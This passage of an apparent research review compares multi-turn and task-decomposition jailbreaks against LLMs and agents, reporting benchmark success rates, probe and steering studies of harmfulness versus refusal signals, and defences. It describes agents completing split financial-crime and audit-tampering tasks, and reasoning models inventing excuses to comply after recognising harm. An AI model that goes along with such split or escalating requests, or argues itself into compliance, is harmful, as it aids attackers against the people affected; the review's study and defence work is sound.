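The multiple-choice tests concern what a model will tell an attacker, while *Hidden in Plain Sight* provides the most direct comparison for what an agent will do. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks set in a test environment with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The researchers built the tasks from 101 handwritten templates so that each would need several dependent steps. They argue that tasks from older benchmarks often don't divide cleanly, which can make splitting look less effective than it would be in practice.

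Seven agents received each task twice, once whole and once split into an average of six subtasks. An attack counted as a success only if the agent passed all of the task's checkpoints. About three quarters of the checkpoints were automatic tests of the result, such as whether a particular row now existed in a database. The rest relied at least partly on a language model's judgement. This standard is stricter than the one most chat studies use, because an agent gets no credit for merely sounding cooperative.

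A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any one subtask, so a typical split task gave the agent six chances to refuse instead of one. Even so, six of the seven agents refused only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split tasks, compared with 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole ones. Their success rates rose from at most 2.8% on whole tasks to between 42.7% and 68.3% on split ones. The seventh agent, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0% when they were split.

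As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. The model never refused, but it didn't complete any of the tasks. Under Brown and colleagues' formula, its score is therefore zero and the uplift equals the full success rate. This may overstate the uplift, because the weak model attempted only the whole tasks. Jones and colleagues also had their weak model work through the split version. Without that control, we can't tell how far a weak agent would get if given the steps.

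The Qwen results suggest that splitting made the tasks easier as well as less conspicuous. Leaving out the tasks it refused, Qwen completed about 21% of the whole tasks and 33% of the split ones, though this comparison is rough because the two groups of tasks are not identical. The opposite happened with the WMDP questions. One likely reason for the difference is that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had already worked out the steps for Qwen. Another is that an agent's intermediate results stay in files and databases, where the next subtask can pick them up intact, while in the question-answering attack a weak model had to piece together an answer from several replies. Easier tasks probably explain some of the other six agents' increases in success too, but those agents refused too many whole tasks for the same calculation to mean much.

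### Failures that were not refusals

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, execution errors by the agent caused most failures on split tasks, from 67.9% to 97.2% depending on the agent, and refusals caused the rest. No single kind of error dominated. The most common for four of the seven agents was misusing a service, for example with a malformed command. Others included losing a value between subtasks and producing an unconvincing forged document.

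A failed attack could still do much of the damage. GPT-5-mini completed 68.3% of the split tasks but passed 87.4% of the checkpoints. The researchers examined 198 of its failures, and in 57% of them the first error came in the last third of the sequence. A real attacker might be able to repair such a mistake and carry on, which the test did not allow for.

The larger models completed fewer of the split tasks than the smaller ones, although one might expect more capable agents to make fewer of these mistakes and so be more dangerous. GPT-5.6-sol completed 48.2%, about 20 points fewer than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7%, about 25 points fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models refused more often, but the extra refusals account for only about half of the GPT gap and a third of the Claude gap. After reading records of the agents' actions, the researchers attributed the failures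 to overthinking. They ran each larger model only once, so the results don't establish that larger models are safer here.

### What the cleared history leaves open

The researchers cleared the conversation after every subtask to imitate an attacker who opens a new account for each request. The agent therefore had only the current instruction and whatever the earlier steps had left in the environment. The results show that a service that judges each request separately can carry out most of a harmful task while reliably refusing the full task when asked for it outright.

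The results are much weaker evidence about the model's judgement. *Hidden in Plain Sight* concludes that current safety mechanisms fail to reason reliably about intent that builds up over several subtasks. But the agents had no record of the earlier instructions. A careful office worker who received six routine requests from different strangers on different days would probably do no better. An unusually suspicious agent could have inspected the files from earlier steps, but an ordinary-looking instruction would have given it no reason to.

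A low refusal rate on the subtasks isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Honest users also export records and edit configuration files, so an agent that refused these steps would probably refuse some legitimate work too. DecompBench contains only harmful tasks, so it can't measure how often that would happen. To test judgement, we would want to present the same subtasks in one continuous conversation and include some honest tasks that look similar. Using one conversation would separate the training gap from the harmless-parts explanation better than anything in the current design.

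### Agents that keep the history

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, tested agents that did have the earlier turns in context. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, contains 365 harmful tasks, mostly from earlier collections. Each task involves one of five tools, such as a browser or a command line, and is written both as a single message and as a conversation of about three turns. A language model read the record of each run and classified it as completed, refused or failed. People who checked a sample of the runs marked as completed agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

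The attack success rate was higher in conversation for all six models, by 16 points on average. The increase was smallest for DeepSeek-v3.2 (8.8 points) and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (27.1 points). DeepSeek's rate had little room to rise, since it completed nearly 89% of the tasks in conversation. Refusal rates fell by between 6.0 and 28.1 points. As in DecompBench, most of the runs that ended in neither success nor refusal were technical failures (74% here).

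So access to the earlier turns did not protect these agents, although they lost much less of their resistance than the agents in DecompBench did. That access may not explain the difference. *Hidden in Plain Sight* allows a closer comparison because it also tested three of its agents on MT-AgentRisk. The figures below are percentages of tasks.

| Agent | Benchmark | Refused whole | Refused split | Completed whole | Completed split |
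|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | DecompBench | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | MT-AgentRisk | 46.0 | 24.4 | 32.6 | 48.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DecompBench | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-AgentRisk | 54.5 | 19.5 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | DecompBench | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | MT-AgentRisk | 20.3 | 7.4 | 29.6 | 50.7 |

All three agents refused more of the split tasks on MT-AgentRisk than on DecompBench. The researchers credit the design of DecompBench, their own benchmark, which they think removes the signs of harm from each subtask more effectively. Clearing the history could have had the same effect, and the table doesn't show which mattered more because the benchmarks differ in both respects. The whole tasks also differ. GPT-5-mini refused 88.3% of them on DecompBench but only 46.0% on MT-AgentRisk, so an attacker had fewer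 refusals to get around on MT-AgentRisk.

Of the 365 conversations in MT-AgentRisk, 30.4% divide the task into subtasks, while the other 69.6% keep it whole and approach it indirectly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues report success rates of 69.4% for split tasks and 73.2% for whole ones, with error margins of about four and three points. On this evidence, splitting was no more effective than other ways of spreading a request over several turns.

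The length of the conversation itself seems to matter. In a test with 70 tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model divided each task more and more finely, and the success rate rose from 14.3% to 58.6% as the conversations grew to ten turns. Adding unrelated simple tasks to the original conversations also raised the rate, though by less. The unrelated tasks did not make the harmful steps look more harmless, so this result is hard to explain by the harmlessness of the parts. It fits better with the idea that the model's training has not prepared it to notice harm in long exchanges. DecompBench showed no consistent relation between the number of subtasks and success, but its longer sequences belonged to different tasks, so the two findings don't really conflict.

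People can also split tasks, perhaps better than a program can. Li and colleagues asked four experienced testers to divide 25 tasks each however they thought best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39% of these tasks when they were sent as single messages and 93% when they were split across a conversation. When a program split the tasks, the model completed 72% of the full benchmark but 88% of a sample of 100 tasks from it, so the testers' advantage over the program may be small. A random sample of that size should rarely differ from the full set by 16 points, so the figures for this model are less certain than the error margins suggest.

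In *Helpful to a Fault*, a 2026 study, agents also completed substantially more illicit tasks when an automated tester followed a step-by-step plan and adapted its messages to their replies than when they were given single prompts. But the tester could correct its mistakes as it went, so this comparison again combines the effect of using several steps with the effect of having several attempts.

### Scripted conversations

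*MultiBreak* removes that difficulty because every model receives the same prepared messages whatever it replies, though it keeps the conversation history. The benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. Conversations still succeeded more often than single prompts, and in the five categories where single prompts had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. *SafeMT* (2025) also reports that vision-language models give more harmful responses in dialogues with more turns.

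The 44.8-point gap probably overstates the advantage, partly because the researchers had selected conversations that had already worked. The gap was also measured in the categories with the lowest single-prompt scores, which tend to include those where single prompts did unusually badly by chance. Almost any second method would look better there. The evidence that the gap grows with the number of turns has a similar weakness, since each conversation length had its own set of aims. A fairer test would put as much effort into selecting single prompts as into selecting conversations.

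The choice of judge can change the results even more. When the target was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Llama Guard rated 83.3% of the conversations as successful on the first try, while GPT-4o-mini rated 26.6% as successful. Human checks of samples showed that no single judge was reliable for every model. For the DeepSeek model, people agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini only 13% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they agreed with Llama Guard 78% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 89% of the time.

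The number of tries had a comparable effect. By the GPT judge's count, allowing ten tries instead of one raised the attack's success rate on the DeepSeek model from 26.6% to 77.9%, with the same conversations and the same splitting. If one study reports a one-try rate for its attack and another reports a ten-try rate, a reader could easily mistake the difference in tries for a difference in method.

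### Search budget and method

*MT-JailBench* tries to separate the two. It first tests two controls separately: a limit of ten interactions with no fresh starts, and a rule that three judges must agree. It then applies both together to its five conversation attacks, on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the attack success rates on two models under the original settings and under both controls.

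| Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, controlled | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 44.7 | 81.1 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 67.3 | 24.1 | 18.3 |

On GPT-5, Crescendo rises from last place to second, and the two attacks with the highest original scores fall to third and last. The original scores would therefore have been a poor guide to which attack to defend against first.

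The two controls affect the attacks differently. On GPT-5, the smaller budget by itself lowered Foot-in-the-Door's success rate by less than 6 points, while the stricter judging lowered it by 59. ActorBreaker depended more on search. Its success rate fell by 20 points with the smaller budget and by 9 with the stricter judging. Chain of Attack's success rate fell sharply under both controls. So only part of the drop in the table comes from removing extra attempts.

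Even after the controls, success rates vary a lot between attacks. On GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded almost four times as often as Foot-in-the-Door with the same limits and judges, which suggests that a conversation is more than a way to get more tries. To find out why, *MT-JailBench* started from Crescendo and replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from another attack. The way an attack writes its messages mattered most. Rewriting a message after a failure and deciding when to retry or start again had more moderate effects.

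However, search and method are not entirely separate. In another test, one attack used the same general strategy on every run, with some randomness in the wording, while another worked through a prepared list of different strategies. The first succeeded in fewer runs, but with enough runs both reached about the same level of success, so a limit on attempts would hurt the second more. The researchers also combined the strongest components of two attacks, and the result beat both originals on 19 of 21 models, so even the best published method is probably not the best possible one.

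All five attacks in *MT-JailBench* are conversations, with no single-prompt attack for comparison and no decomposition attack that uses separate contexts. It can therefore correct the published success rates of conversations, but it can't show whether a conversation beats one well-designed message. The problems it found affect the main results on decomposition less. Brown and colleagues gave every attack the same number of calls and scored multiple-choice answers, which leave a judge little room to be lenient. DecompBench sent each subtask once per run and mostly used fixed rules to check the outcome.

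## Whether the model fails to see the harm or sees it and complies

When a conversation leads a model step by step to a forbidden answer, the model may have failed to detect that the conversation had become harmful, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. If it missed the harm, it probably needs better training on conversations. If it detected the harm, developers could instead try to strengthen the link between detection and refusal, or have a monitor read the model's internal signal of harm and intervene.

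The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each piece of text to predict the next word. Two studies of escalating conversations seem to draw opposite conclusions from these activations.

### Reading a concept from activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so the same word has different activations after different conversations.

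A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They run labelled examples through the model, record the activations and fit the probe to predict the labels. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations.

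Researchers can also look for a *direction* that corresponds to a concept. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, give the standard formula, a difference of means:

*v* = normalize(mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts).

Both means come from the same layer and token position, and normalizing scales their difference to length one. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with a mean of (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). To score a new prompt, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A prompt with activations (4, 7) scores 4 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 4, so the second activation has no effect.

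Researchers often use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well such scores separate two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three harmful conversations score 9, 6 and 4 and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1, the harmful one scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

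The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores fell by 5, it would still be 0.89. But a detector with a fixed alarm level of 5.5, which caught two of the three harmful conversations before, would now catch none.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the groups, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. Liu, He and colleagues state this limit for their own probes in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. The information also may not concern harm at all. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

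### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

For a model to register harm and still comply, its activations must represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found evidence that they do in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes the tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of a turn. Their prompts included harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the prompt was harmful, while those at the end of the input clustered by whether the model would refuse.

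Zhao and colleagues then tested what the two signals do by *steering*, or adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding either direction could make the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone did not show how the two differed. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

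The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because models also use "No" to refuse, so the refusal direction might have produced it whatever the model's judgement was. A reader raised a similar concern in a comment on the researchers' online summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words.

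Some single-prompt jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness signal in a Qwen2 model. It correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model.

Not every jailbreak produces this pattern. Chua and colleagues compared three single-prompt attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With a role-playing attack, the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt stayed high and the refusal signal fell. With PAIR's rewritten prompts, the harmfulness signal fell and the refusal signal stayed high. An attack that disguised the request as computer code lowered both. So even single-prompt attacks differ in whether they hide the harm from the model.

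They also read the activations from the first 32 tokens of the model's answer. By then both signals had returned strongly for the role-playing attack and PAIR, and more moderately for the code attack, but the model carried on answering. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a similar drift in three models, whose activations often looked benign at the end of a jailbreak prompt and moved towards the harmful region as the models wrote their answers. If escalating conversations worked the same way, we would expect a probe to classify the final answer as harmful.

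### The answer looks more benign as the conversation grows

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the model usually fails to see the harm. They studied the final answers in five Crescendo conversations that had succeeded against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. They kept the wording of each answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it, starting with only the last exchange and adding earlier ones until the whole conversation was included.

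The researchers trained their probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges, and the probes correctly classified more than 99% of the tokens held back for testing. When they applied the probes to the Crescendo answers, the share of tokens labelled harmful tended to fall as they restored more of the conversation, usually most sharply from one exchange to two. When they replaced the whole history with a direct request for the forbidden content, the share rose considerably, although the answer was identical. Both the defended model and the original Llama model showed this pattern.

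Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model keeps answering because no message is explicitly harmful, so its activations stay in a region associated with benign text. By the last turn, they suggest, the model has all the material for the forbidden answer but still represents that answer as benign.

This helps explain why circuit breakers stop nearly all unfamiliar single-turn attacks but let through more than half of the automated Crescendo attacks. The defence learns to disrupt activations like those in its own set of harmful examples, and the probes' harmful examples came from the same set. A benign label from a probe is therefore fairly direct evidence that the answer doesn't resemble what the defence learned to interrupt.

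It is harder to conclude that the model failed to recognise the harm. Answer tokens carry information about the text before them, and in the probes' training data the harmful answers followed harmful requests. The probes may therefore have learned partly to detect an openly harmful request earlier in the context. A Crescendo conversation contains no such request, so the probes would register less harm even if the model recognised the answer as harmful, and more once the researchers put a direct request back in. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much their probes captured harmfulness and how much they captured some other difference between the training examples and the conversations.

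Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results are another reason for caution. A simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 63.3% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included conversations. A variant that missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks wrongly flagged 75.4% of the harmless multi-turn conversations. When a probe labels a long harmful conversation benign, the error may therefore be in the probe rather than the model.

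Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two further tests to see which parts of the conversation matter. When they put the whole history into one user message, the attack generally still worked and the probes' readings barely changed. When they blocked the model's earlier replies from influencing the final answer, the share of harmful tokens rose in some conversations but changed much less in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more.

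### Harmful conversations become easier to tell apart

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran a broader study and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested three automated attacks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) on three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). For each attack, they made 20 attempts at every goal, with up to ten turns per attempt.

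They computed one harmfulness direction from single prompts and another from the last turn of whole conversations. Both used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, so that subtracting one mean from the other would remove most of the effect of topic. They then scored conversations about 100 new goals, half of them harmful, using activations from the user's messages, not the model's answers.

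The AUROC rose from early to late turns, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The direction from whole conversations separated the two groups best, especially in the middle and later layers. Removing the earlier turns generally lowered the AUROC, which suggests the last message alone doesn't carry all the signal. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harmfulness.

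The rise in AUROC has other possible explanations. As the researchers note, the later messages in an attack may simply be more explicit. Also, the harmful and harmless test goals were not matched by topic, as the training goals were. Many of the harmless ones were everyday questions, such as how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag. Even a probe that only detects topics should get better at distinguishing a conversation about turkey from one about crime as both go on. The directions may also have picked up the style of a particular attack, since they worked best on conversations from the attack that had produced them, and directions from different attacks pointed in fairly different ways.

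Husieva and Alvarez also report that the harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with the refusal direction, which would fit a model that detects harm but complies anyway. But their "refusal" direction is the difference between successful and failed attacks. Both groups had harmful goals, so the subtraction would remove much of the harmfulness they shared, and we should expect weak alignment whether or not the model links harmfulness to refusal. A failed attack also isn't necessarily a refusal, because the label depended on a score for the final answer, and a poor answer could score low too. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments, which used single prompts, are still better evidence that the two signals are separate.

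### Whether the findings conflict

One study examined tokens in the model's answer, and the other examined tokens in the user's messages. This could explain the disagreement if a model detected harm in the request but stopped detecting it while writing. With single-prompt jailbreaks, though, the harm signal tends to grow as the model writes, so the choice of tokens is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

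The source of the probe or direction seems to matter more. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) read activations on the input side, as Husieva and Alvarez did, but measured them against a scale fitted to isolated prompts. The attack it studied fills the context with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With more examples, the same harmful query moved steadily from the harmful side of the scale to the benign side. *GRAF* (2025) also reports that harmful queries moved slightly closer to harmless ones as the dialogue history grew. So activations on input tokens can shift towards "benign" too, at least on a scale fitted to short prompts.

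| Tokens read | Scale from single prompts or exchanges | Scale from whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The same harmful query looks more benign as context grows (*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*) | Harmful and harmless conversations become easier to separate (Husieva and Alvarez) |
| Model's answer | The same harmful answer looks more benign as turns accumulate (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | None of these studies tested this |

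The two studies also used different measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted how many tokens fell on the harmful side of a fixed boundary, while Husieva and Alvarez compared the scores of harmful conversations with those of harmless ones. As in the example where all six scores fell by 5, harmful conversations could drift to the harmless side of the boundary and still score higher than harmless ones of the same length, so both findings could be true of the same model.

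Compressing the conversation into one message barely changed the readings in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, but it generally lowered the AUROC in Husieva and Alvarez's. The direction from whole conversations may have fitted the compressed format less well because it came from text with normal turn markers. A lower AUROC also doesn't mean that the model treated the compressed version as more benign.

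Single-prompt scales do not always fail on conversations. A detector by Liu and colleagues, which combined several layers and was trained only on single prompts, reached 97.0% accuracy on a set of harmful and harmless conversations. However, the two kinds of conversation came from different datasets, so differences in style could have made the task easier.

Together, the studies suggest that the activations often contain signs of a harmful conversation, but not in the form that single-prompt training taught the model to refuse. This would fit the training-gap explanation, but it does not show that the model sees the harm and complies. The conversation's text is in the context, so a good enough probe can often recover its subject from the activations even if nothing later in the model uses that information.

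### An experiment that could decide

All the models in the two studies of conversations had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest deployed models. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined only five conversations in depth, all successful attacks, so they could not check whether the probes rate failed attacks as more harmful. Neither study changed the activations to see whether the model's behaviour would change.

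A better test would use one set of conversations to fill in the table above. Researchers would score both the user's messages and the model's answers, on scales built from single prompts and on scales built from whole conversations. Each attack would need a matching harmless conversation of the same length and on the same topic, such as a history lesson that never turns harmful. Researchers should report the AUROC and the share of conversations that cross a fixed boundary.

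Steering the model during the last turn of a successful attack would help decide whether it missed the harm or saw it and complied. If it missed the harm, its harmfulness signal should be lower than when it refuses a direct request, and raising the signal to that level should bring the refusals back. If the signal was already that high, the model had registered the harm, and we would expect strengthening the refusal signal to restore refusals, while raising the harmfulness signal further would do little. The harmfulness direction would first have to pass the "Certainly" or "No" test in long conversations, since otherwise it might only track the topic.

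Researchers would need to apply the same steering to the matched harmless conversations, because if it makes the model refuse everything, the result is not evidence about the attack. They would also have to read the outputs. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), switching off the first attention layer of a small model reduced its refusals to zero on an automatic count, but the model was producing gibberish rather than complying.

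Chua and colleagues' training method comes closest to such an intervention. It trains a model so that harmful text, in both the prompt and the answer, raises the harmfulness and refusal signals together. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 6.0%. The success rate of the code attack, which barely raised the model's harmfulness signal, fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. We would expect roughly this pattern if the method works by linking refusal to a signal the model already has.

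However, ordinary refusal training on the same data worked just as well against PAIR, holding the attack's success rate to 4.7%. Linking the signals had a clearer benefit on harmless requests. In one test, the model refused only 3.5% of them, compared with 23.9% after ordinary refusal training. Chua and colleagues did not test the method on escalating conversations, so it is unclear whether those behave more like PAIR or the code attack.

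### Subtasks in separate contexts

Neither finding applies to a decomposition attack, because both depend on the earlier turns of a growing conversation, which the model never has in such an attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the answer's activations changed as they restored earlier turns, and Husieva and Alvarez found that the separation weakened when they removed those turns.

Suppose one of the three classmates asks the tutor for 1.1025 times 1.05 in a new chat, and another pupil asks the same thing while practising. The tutor's context contains the same text both times, so its activations are the same too. Every probe must therefore give the two requests the same score, and steering has the same effect on both. The AUROC for telling such requests apart is 0.5, regardless of the model's size or the probe's quality. It makes little sense to ask whether the tutor noticed the cheating,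 because nothing in its context distinguishes cheating from practice.

In practice, a subtask's wording may reveal its purpose, or an agent may find files from earlier steps that bring part of the history back into its context. Probes could detect these clues, but the guard models in *Hidden in Plain Sight* labelled nearly all the isolated subtasks benign, so there may often be little to detect. If the attacker keeps all the subtasks in one chat, the model has them all in context, and the question of whether it registers the harm applies again.

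## Whether better reasoning, over text and images, makes models safer

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, which could make step-by-step task induction either harder or easier. A model that thinks further ahead could work out where the steps lead. If the pupil's three multiplications arrive in one chat, a tutor that reasons about them could notice that together they solve the exercise, and decline the last one. But the same ability could also let the model put the steps together for the attacker. A tutor with a strong habit of finishing calculations might spot the connection and give the final answer before the pupil asked for it.

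Both expectations apply only when the parts share a context.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models let the user switch reasoning off, so we can compare the same model with and without reasoning while changing little else. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested five such models on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. The first four columns of figures below show the percentage of text-only requests that each model refused.

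| Model | Harmful, reasoning off | Harmful, reasoning on | Harmless, reasoning off | Harmless, reasoning on | *d*′ off | *d*′ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 79.8 | 77.1 | 19.9 | 12.9 | 1.68 | 1.87 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4 | 76.8 | 31.5 | 3.5 | 2.17 | 2.54 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 93.9 | 90.7 | 43.6 | 22.9 | 1.71 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.2 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 57.6 | 1.26 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.6 | 92.7 | 81.4 | 40.9 | 1.30 | 1.68 |

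With reasoning on, all five models refused fewer harmful requests, which looks like a point for the pessimists. But they also refused fewer harmless ones, usually by a much larger margin. Signal detection theory, which Zhang and colleagues use for their main results, separates two things that a refusal rate mixes together. If *H* is the share of harmful requests refused and *F* the share of harmless ones refused, then

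*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. The sensitivity *d*′ measures how well the refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold *c* rises as the model refuses fewer requests of either kind.

Applying the first formula to the refusal rates gives the last two columns of the table. Both *d*′ and the threshold *c* rise for every model, so reasoning made these models better at telling the two kinds of request apart but also less inclined to refuse. A developer could in principle use the better discrimination to refuse more harmful requests without turning away more honest users, but these models became more helpful instead. InternVL3.5 is the extreme case, going from answering about 5% of the harmful requests to answering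 23%.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a clearer benefit in smaller open models. Longer reasoning made them noticeably more resistant to prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the model has to process) and to attempts to extract information. When the attacker could read the reasoning, however, longer reasoning made them less resistant. The models in those tests also had a fixed rule to follow, whereas a model that has to judge whether a request is harmful has less to check its reasoning against.

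### Models that argue themselves into complying

Developers often train models to reason at length using problems in mathematics, science and programming. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that this training, though unrelated to safety, can undo a model's refusals. The model writes in its chain of thought that a request is harmful, then gives a reason to help anyway. It may write that the user is a security professional or is writing a story, even if the user said neither. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the excuses resemble those that attackers put into single-prompt attacks, although nobody is trying to deceive the model.

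The researchers gave 313 openly harmful requests to open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the versions with reasoning training did so 60% to 95% of the time. Self-jailbreaking appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of those harmful answers, so something else must explain the rest. The judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the threshold for a harmful answer was only 2, which probably inflates the absolute rates. The same threshold applied to the original models, however, so it doesn't explain the difference.

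The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal before the excuse appeared. The models had not simply copied the excuses from their training data, either. One of them had learned to reason from 1,000 science problems and puzzles, and a search of that data found none of the phrases typical of the excuses.

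Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses had any effect by stopping the model after a self-jailbreaking sentence and having it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered a measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed both by 0.2 or less. When Yong and Bach raised the harmfulness signal again, the model went back to refusing. The studies of escalating conversations did not try this intervention.

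To fix this, Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 problems and retrained the model from its original version. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science, but about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences. The training seems to have taught the model to refuse despite such sentences more than to stop producing them.

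All of these requests stated the whole task, so the study doesn't measure task induction directly. But the models continued even after their reasoning had uncovered the harm. This undermines the expectation that better reasoning will make models safer, which assumes that a model will refuse once it recognizes the harm. In a split task, the model wouldn't even have to invent an innocent purpose, because each step already suggests one.

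### Checking for harm before solving

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly and still answered them. The paper attributes this to the order of the reasoning. Models trained on mathematics and code usually restate the problem and then solve it, without ever having to decide whether to solve it.

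The researchers retrained their models to include such a stage. The models restate the problem in one sentence, judge in another whether the request is harmful and why, and then either stop or go on to solve it. A tutor that reasoned this way would write that the pupil wants 1.157625 times 1,200, that this would complete a graded exercise, and that it should stop.

Teaching the new order took about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmful examples ended just after the judgement, while the harmless ones continued with reasoning that an existing model had produced. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one graphics card. Merely instructing a model to analyse the user's intent first worked much less well. In one case the model concluded that a request was unethical and illegal but still wrote what the user wanted.

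The test most relevant to this report used automated Crescendo conversations. The original reasoning models gave harmful answers in 52.5% of them and the retrained ones in 15%. For models trained on two earlier safety datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, the figures were 32.5% and 22.5% respectively. According to In and colleagues, the retrained models refused when the conversation turned from general questions towards the target, and kept refusing after that. This fits the hopeful expectation, and the timing was better than that of the tutor, which recognised the exercise only at the third question.

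The test may have been small. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each method was tested on 40 conversations. The lead over STAR-1 would then be only three conversations. The drop from 52.5% is much less likely than that lead to be due to chance.

As in *TRACE*, training on single requests was enough for a large improvement. The improvement was no greater for conversations than for disguised single prompts, as the ordinary-jailbreak explanation predicts. On the single-prompt jailbreaks that worked best against the retrained models, the average rate of harmful answers across five model sizes fell by about 75%, from 88% to 22%. For Crescendo's conversations, the cut was 71%.

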